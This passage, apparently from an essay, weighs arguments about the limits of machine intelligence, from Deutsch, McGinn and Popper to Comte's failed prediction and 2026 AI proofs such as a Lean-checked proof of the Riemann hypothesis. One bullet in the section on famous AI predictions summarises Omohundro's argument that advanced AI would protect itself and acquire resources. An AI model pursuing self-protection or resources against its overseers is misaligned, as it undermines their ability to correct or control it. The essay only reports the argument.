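Landgrebe and Smith think intelligent behaviour requires the whole system, so they doubt that a simulation could leave anything out. They argue that even a partial fault, such as the effect of a drug, harms the way the brain works. But such faults usually make people less capable by degrees. Someone who has had three glasses of wine can usually still hold a conversation, and many people recover a good deal after a stroke.

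Landgrebe and Smith concede that a brain might be simulable in principle, but say this is compatible with their claim that nobody can obtain the necessary models in practice. An inability to measure 10²⁶ particles is a practical limit, which is much weaker than the mathematical impossibility they claim in their abstract. Their opponents' argument is also incomplete, because proving that a suitable program exists doesn't provide the program or a way to find it.

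The last objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible history and wouldn't predict what happens in an open environment. But every person's life is also only one history, and a machine can behave intelligently without making such predictions, just as people do.

Some defenders of AI appeal to a theorem about neural networks. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is a function of this kind, some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith correctly object that the theorem doesn't show that training would find that network.

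They also doubt that human behaviour is a fixed function, because people and their surroundings keep changing. But the function's input can include the past. A woman who greets her neighbour warmly on Monday and coldly on Friday may be following a fixed function if Friday's input includes an insult from Wednesday.

Deutsch knew that showing AGI is possible doesn't tell anyone how to build it. In an abridged essay on the Oxford Martin School website (2012), he wrote that AGI "must be possible" because of the universality of computation, but that the field had made "no progress whatever" in sixty years. He thought researchers first needed a philosophical account of how people create explanations. He said that designing an AGI as a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas was like treating infectious diseases by balancing the bodily humours.

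Developers nevertheless trained language models on text and then on rewards, and AI systems proved famous conjectures in 2026. Deutsch's verdict on this method looks wrong, at least for mathematics. He had argued from principle against one barrier and then proposed another in much the same way.

However, Deutsch has said what would persuade him that a machine is generally intelligent. In September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether a model that worked out quantum gravity and explained its thinking would count as AGI. Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

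### Concepts that a mind cannot grasp

An AI that matched people might also share their blind spots. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that thing, just as a rat can't grasp the concept of an electron. He argued that people are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. Introspection reveals consciousness and observing a brain reveals cells, but neither reveals both, and McGinn thought no theory built from either could ever identify the link between them.

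The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that any mind with fixed inborn mechanisms is probably unable to think some thoughts. In a debate with Piaget in 1975, he also argued that learning can't extend the range of thoughts a mind can have. To learn a new concept, he argued, a child has to guess what it means and test the guess, and the child can build the guess only from concepts it already has. For example, a child who learns that an aunt is a parent's sister must already have the concepts of parent and sister.

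David Deutsch thinks that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can understand, and that any true AI would be one too. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the argument from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If brains lack something else, he argued, part of the world has no explanation, and believing that is as arbitrary as believing in the supernatural.

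The second half of Deutsch's reply doesn't work, because something that no human can explain may still have an explanation. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch also has to assume that humans have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees haven't, and that all minds above it have the same range. Computers do have such a threshold, because any universal machine can compute whatever another can, given enough time and memory. But mathematicians could prove this only because they had an exact definition of computation, and nobody has one for explanation. Deutsch himself describes his claim that every AI would be a universal explainer as a guess.

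Several people in the same discussion also doubt that extra computing brings understanding. One points out that a person following a program's instructions by hand need not understand what the program is about, like the man in Searle's thought experiment who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The same commenter adds that a child in kindergarten who was taught the rules of Boolean logic could apply them correctly without having any idea what they were for.

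Deutsch gave a fuller defence in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch*. He said that if understanding something requires a special part of the brain, that part is a kind of computer, and an artificial device that sent the same signals would work just as well. For instance, a person born without the part needed for love could use such a device instead.

Patel doubted that everybody could explain quantum computing, when more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey and struggled to add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch attributed these difficulties to what people have learned and want to learn, except in cases of brain damage. He mentioned someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it.

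Deutsch also said that an ape could have a fully human intellect if somebody made intricate enough changes to its neurons. That makes his claim much weaker than it first sounds. If an ape can understand quantum theory in this sense, then being able to understand something only means that one could be turned into a mind that does. McGinn could agree that people have no permanent limits of that kind and still say that people as they are will never understand consciousness.

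Plasticity can therefore remove closure for a mind that can change its own structure as well as its beliefs. Fodor's argument doesn't rule this out, because it is about learning, and getting new brain circuits isn't learning. But the original mind remains closed to the same concepts. One commenter says that a version of him with a slowly augmented brain might come to understand anything, but couldn't explain it all to him as he is now. The new mind may also have blind spots. Even if every concept can be grasped by some mind, one mind might not be able to grasp them all.

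A closed mind would also have trouble choosing the right change, because it can't describe the concept it lacks. It could still notice that it keeps failing at certain problems, try changes to itself, and keep those that help, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its coding agents.

If Deutsch is right, one limit on AI is that no machine could understand anything that people couldn't also understand with enough extra speed and memory. An AI could therefore surpass human understanding only by being faster or remembering more.

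### Room above the human level

The arguments from the brain and from universality show at most that human-level AI is possible. The brain is an example only of human-level intelligence, and Chalmers accepted that emulation alone doesn't clearly lead any further. Beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Faster hardware would help, since an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would do a year's thinking in about nine hours, but Chalmers didn't count speed alone as greater intelligence.

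To get further, he used an argument the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine slightly better than people at designing machines could design a better one, which could design a better one still. This works only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who designed the first. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no generation will ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than those people.

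The two sequences begin with the same step, and the existence of human brains is consistent with both. The figures also depend on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers noted that if the argument succeeds on one scale, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest possible intelligence. That is a sensible guess, and physics allows computers far faster than any brain, but neither shows how much further a series of improvements would go before the gains ran out.

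## Why the question resists an answer in advance

How long such gains would last depends partly on discoveries nobody has made yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no scientific method can predict discoveries. If he was right, anyone who sets a limit on all future machines, or promises that there is none, does so without knowing what those machines will be like.

### Discoveries nobody has made yet

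Popper made the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His target was the view, which he attributed to Marxists among others, that scientific laws let people predict the course of history. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* breaks the argument into three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow.
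3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper thought the second step was convincing in itself. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his reason: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." For example, someone who described the transformer in full detail in 1990 would have invented it then, rather than predicted its invention in 2017.

The Mises Wire essay objects that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know later and nobody knows now, then of course nobody knows them now. A professor could truthfully tell a class that they can't know the answers they don't know, but that wouldn't show that the exam contains any questions they can't answer. People can also foresee an invention in outline without knowing how to build it, as some did with television at the start of the twentieth century.

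So Popper did not have the strict proof he thought he had. But as the essay accepts, discoveries have surprised people so often that more surprises are very likely. One surprise in the design of machines can overturn a claim about all machines.

The same uncertainty affects people who expect AI to keep improving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains how he distinguished laws from trends. A law holds everywhere, whereas a trend is only what has happened so far, and it may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Rising scores on AI tests are a trend. Popper thought astronomers could predict eclipses only because the solar system is isolated and keeps repeating the same motions, neither of which is true of AI research.

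A theorem can establish a limit in advance. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no construction with a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. He didn't have to guess what later geometers would try, because his proof covers every such construction. It doesn't cover other tools, and Archimedes already knew how to trisect any angle using a ruler with two marks.

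The halting theorem applies to every Turing machine that anyone will ever build. But using a result like this to show a limit on all future AI requires predicting that every future AI will be a Turing machine, or will follow explicit rules, or will learn only from recorded data.

### The chemistry of the stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people might determine the stars' shapes, distances and movements, but that "we would never know how to study by any means their chemical composition". *Auguste Comte's Blunder* (Hearnshaw, 2010) traces how astronomers proved him wrong.

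A flame with salt in it glows yellow because hot sodium gives off light at two particular wavelengths. A prism spreads sunlight into a band of colours crossed by dark lines, and two of these lines fall at the same wavelengths. In 1859, two years after Comte's death, the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff concluded that sodium in the Sun was absorbing that part of its light. He later identified iron, calcium, magnesium, nickel and chromium there. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller had described the spectra of about fifty stars and reported nine elements in one of them, Aldebaran, though they were apparently wrong about four.

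Comte based his claim on the view that all study of the stars had to reduce to "simple visual observations", according to a longer extract in the American Institute of Physics' *Comte's Bad Prediction*. He was more or less right, since Kirchhoff and Huggins found the elements by looking at light, but he underestimated how much looking could reveal. His argument needed its own linking premise, that chemists can analyse only what they can get hold of, which probably seemed too obvious to state.

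Hearnshaw calls Comte's mistake excusable, because the stars seemed impossibly far away and nobody published a measured distance to one until 1838. But Joseph Fraunhofer had already published the first clues. He had studied the dark lines in sunlight and found that the spectra of Sirius and Betelgeuse differ. Comte evidently hadn't read his papers. Malabou made a similar mistake in 2004, when she contrasted plastic brains with computers even though computers could already learn.

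Astronomers did not find out how much of each element a star contains until the 1940s. They first needed quantum theory, years of laboratory measurements, and a theory of how atoms lose electrons in hot gas. Comte could not have foreseen any of these. In 1925 Cecilia Payne calculated that hydrogen and helium greatly outnumber the other elements in stars, but she doubted her own result. Someone who said in 1900 that nobody could measure a star's composition would have been right for decades, but would not have found a limit on what people can know.

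### One success against any number of failures

Comte's claim covered every method that anyone would ever think of, so a single working method was enough to refute it. Likewise, a single AI that does a certain task would refute the claim that no AI can do it. No number of failures could refute the opposite claim, that some possible machine can do the task, because the next design might work.

Experiments can therefore show that a machine can do something people called impossible, but they cannot show that a task is beyond every possible machine. The list of things wrongly called impossible can only get longer, whether or not limits exist, so a long list is weaker evidence against limits than it seems.

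Sceptics have also been right. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometry problems, including trisecting the angle. The academy had no proof that any of these things was impossible, but its judgement has held up in all four cases. Mathematicians later settled the three geometry problems with proofs, the last in 1882, and the laws of thermodynamics explain why perpetual motion machines fail. Centuries of failed attempts alone would not have settled the matter.

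A failed attempt is stronger evidence that a task is impossible if the attempt was likely to succeed had the task been possible. Suppose a task is possible, and a hundred independent attempts each have a 1 per cent chance of success. There is a 37 per cent chance that all of them fail, so a hundred failures are weak evidence of impossibility. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance, the chance that all hundred fail is only about 1 in 38,000, and the same record is strong evidence. Nobody knows these chances for AI. Attempts at AI aren't independent either, since researchers copy each other's methods, and a thousand programs built on one idea may all fail for the same reason.

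### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to see how a single success affects claims of impossibility, because people can check a proof far more strictly than a conversation or a painting. It is also where Lucas and Penrose looked for the difference between minds and machines.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list the main events of 2026. In May, AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had been open for eighty years. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these problems in 2000. Mathematicians argued about how much of the credit for the solution belonged to people. In October, OpenAI released hundreds more results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof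 of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, puts the number at 377 and cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that most came from a single prompt.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859.

The hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498, so the estimate is 130 too high. The Riemann hypothesis implies that, for every x above about 2,657, the formula's error is less than

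√x · ln x / 8π,

which is about 550 when x is a million. Computers can check this for one value of x after another, but only a proof can cover them all. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results now hold without the "if".

The proof is about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Eight days before its release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof of this kind. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it depend on a bug in Lean?

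The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (21 November 2026) certified that the proof passed on all four points. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted, and several independent programs checked the reasoning. Two of these programs have been proved, using set theory, never to accept a false proof. By Gödel's second theorem, set theory can't prove its own consistency, so relying on these programs still requires some trust, but no more than mathematicians already place in set theory.

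People have disagreed about how much of the proof is Claude's. *Re* (Borretti, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of wanting to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guiding the work to a similar situation for the full problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." So the proof doesn't show that Claude would have found the approach alone. The October results are better evidence of what AI can do with little help, though none of those problems was as famous.

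### Whether a proof needs a reader

De Toffoli and Duede don't think the Riemann proof serves the purpose of a proof. They argue that mathematicians should be able to share and understand a proof, and that it should give them insight into why the theorem is true. In principle, a reader can also check each step of a proof alone instead of trusting an expert's word, but no person can read 17 million lines of Lean.

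*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version of the proof would run to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge was joking when he said it would run to more than 250,000. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls Hilbert's older and much drier definition of a proof as a derivation in a formal system. The Riemann proof essentially meets this standard, though almost nothing in mathematics journals does. Nesterov compares proofs with programs, noting that everybody calls a neural network a program even though nobody can explain how its numbers distinguish cats from dogs.

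Readable proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that aimed to prove the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. A mathematician who wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true could rely more on the Lean proof, even though nobody could read it.

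*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) goes further than De Toffoli and Duede, arguing that even a sound AI proof has "no value at all" unless it contributes to what mathematicians do together. That seems too strong, given the hundreds of conditional results that no longer depend on an unproved assumption. Even if it were right, it would concern what mathematicians should want from a proof, not what machines can do.

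If a proof requires human understanding, the same 17 million lines would become a proof on the day somebody understood them, although nothing about the machine had changed. Some people are already trying to understand them. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide to the argument, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems within two days of the announcement. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that the draft doesn't prove. If AI systems keep failing to explain such proofs to specialists, critics will have found a real and measurable weakness.

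### Moving the target

Less than a week after the Riemann proof, a fellow researcher told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI was incapable of genuine creativity because no AI had ever come up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) complains that people are moving the goalposts faster than ever. He imagines the same colleague one day dismissing a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun as simple engineering.

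Häggström also found a flaw in the new test. Mathematicians take years to decide which open questions are important, and the best AI systems had been doing independent research-level mathematics for less than a year. So AI could not pass, however good its questions were.

Changing a test can be reasonable. Many people once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence. When programs that could do little else became champions, people learned that chess didn't require it and looked for better tests. But anyone who had said that no machine could play chess well was still wrong. Changing the test becomes a problem when someone does it after a machine succeeds and then treats the original claim as if it were still true.

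This is easy to do without noticing because "intelligence" and "creativity" are vague terms. Their vagueness also helps the other side, because a company can announce human-level AI by choosing a definition that is easy to meet.

When AI systems solve a series of famous problems, a critic can reasonably suspect that those problems happened to suit machines. Choosing the problem beforehand guards against this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of powerful AI. That makes the proof harder to dismiss as a coincidence than a success on a problem chosen afterwards.

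### What the proofs count against

The 2026 results are strong evidence against the expectation that machines can't produce deep mathematics because they lack insight. Turing encountered a more general version in 1950, the claim that a machine could never do anything really new. A defender can say that the insight came from Alpöge, but this is harder to say of results that came from one prompt. A defender can also say that machines found the proofs without any insight, but then a lack of insight doesn't stop machines from finding such proofs. Penrose's view that mathematical understanding is beyond computation is compatible with this second reply, but it is then less useful for predicting what computers will fail to do.

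The results don't affect the logical claim about Gödel sentences. Let L be the formal system that Lean uses. The proof shows that the Riemann hypothesis is a theorem of L. By Gödel's second theorem, if L is consistent, its consistency sentence Con(L) is not a theorem of L. Both would still be true if AI systems proved every conjecture that mathematicians have ever published. Lucas expected machines to outdo people in nearly every respect, so he would not have needed to change his argument in response to the news of November 2026.

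Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that a machine could not settle the Riemann hypothesis. Most of the conjectures that mathematicians care about may not be among the truths that a formal system cannot prove. People who cited the theorem as a reason to expect machines to be poor mathematicians were adding a prediction of their own.

### How famous predictions fared

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to judge such predictions more systematically. They separated what each one claimed from what it was based on, such as a model of how something works, an expert's judgement or a philosophical argument. They then applied this method to five cases:

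- the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped for a significant advance in one summer
- Dreyfus's criticism of early AI
- Searle's thought experiment about the Chinese rulebook
- Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*
- a paper by Steve Omohundro, which argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources

As Armstrong summarised the results, experts were generally overconfident, and explicit models did better than expert judgement. Experts' dates for future AI were especially unreliable, and all types of prediction needed to allow for more uncertainty.

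Forecasts can err in either direction. Simon predicted that machines would do any human work within twenty years, which was far too early. But according to Yudkowsky, a week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Häggström had done better in September 2025. Asked whether a human or an AI would solve the problem, he chose AI, but warned that he could not know.

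*AI prediction case study 2*, a draft of the part on Dreyfus, classifies his criticism as claims about problems in the field and about the field as a whole. It lists their basis as philosophical argument, non-expert judgement, and the "outside view", or judging a project by how similar ones have turned out. Dreyfus had compared AI to alchemy, where early successes also led people to expect much more than they got.

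His record suggests why a philosophical critique can be useful even when its conclusion goes too far. Researchers could check whether a program relied on the assumptions he had identified, and whether programs that did kept failing as he described. This part of his work required no knowledge of future machines, unlike his claims about digital computers in general.

Searle's argument is similarly useful as a warning against inferring from good answers alone that a machine understands them. It applies as much to language models as to the programs of 1980, because it concerns a mistake in people's reasoning and doesn't depend on how the machine works.

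### How to state a limit

A claimed limit can be tested only if its proponents specify which systems it covers and what result would count against it. Buzzard did the second for formal proofs with four questions. He published them before the Riemann proof appeared, so nobody could say he had chosen them to make it pass or fail.

The claim that AI can't come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis could be improved in the same way. Suppose an AI system and twenty number theorists each write ten new questions. An organiser removes the names and shuffles the questions, and other specialists choose the ones they would be willing to spend a year on. If the claim is right, they will choose the machine's questions less often than people's. Whoever makes the claim should also say beforehand whether it covers a system that a mathematician guides, as Alpöge guided Claude, and how much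 computing time the system may use. Otherwise, either side can reinterpret the result afterwards.

If a machine did a task as well as people, the claim that no machine ever will would be false, whatever failures followed. A poor result would show only that this system did badly with the time and help it had. To conclude that no machine will ever succeed, we would also have to identify what prevents success and show that no redesign could remove it.

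Minsky and Papert's work on perceptrons shows how much it matters whether a claimed limit identifies a specific obstacle. Readers could tell from their parity theorem which changes might get around the limit. Their guess about deeper networks identified no obstacle, and nobody could have known in 1969 what evidence would bear on it.

People who think there is no barrier should accept similar conditions. The claim that "some machine will do it some day" can never be shown to be false, so it needs a date, or at least a budget. Markram's forecast of a simulated brain had a date, so everybody could see when it had failed.
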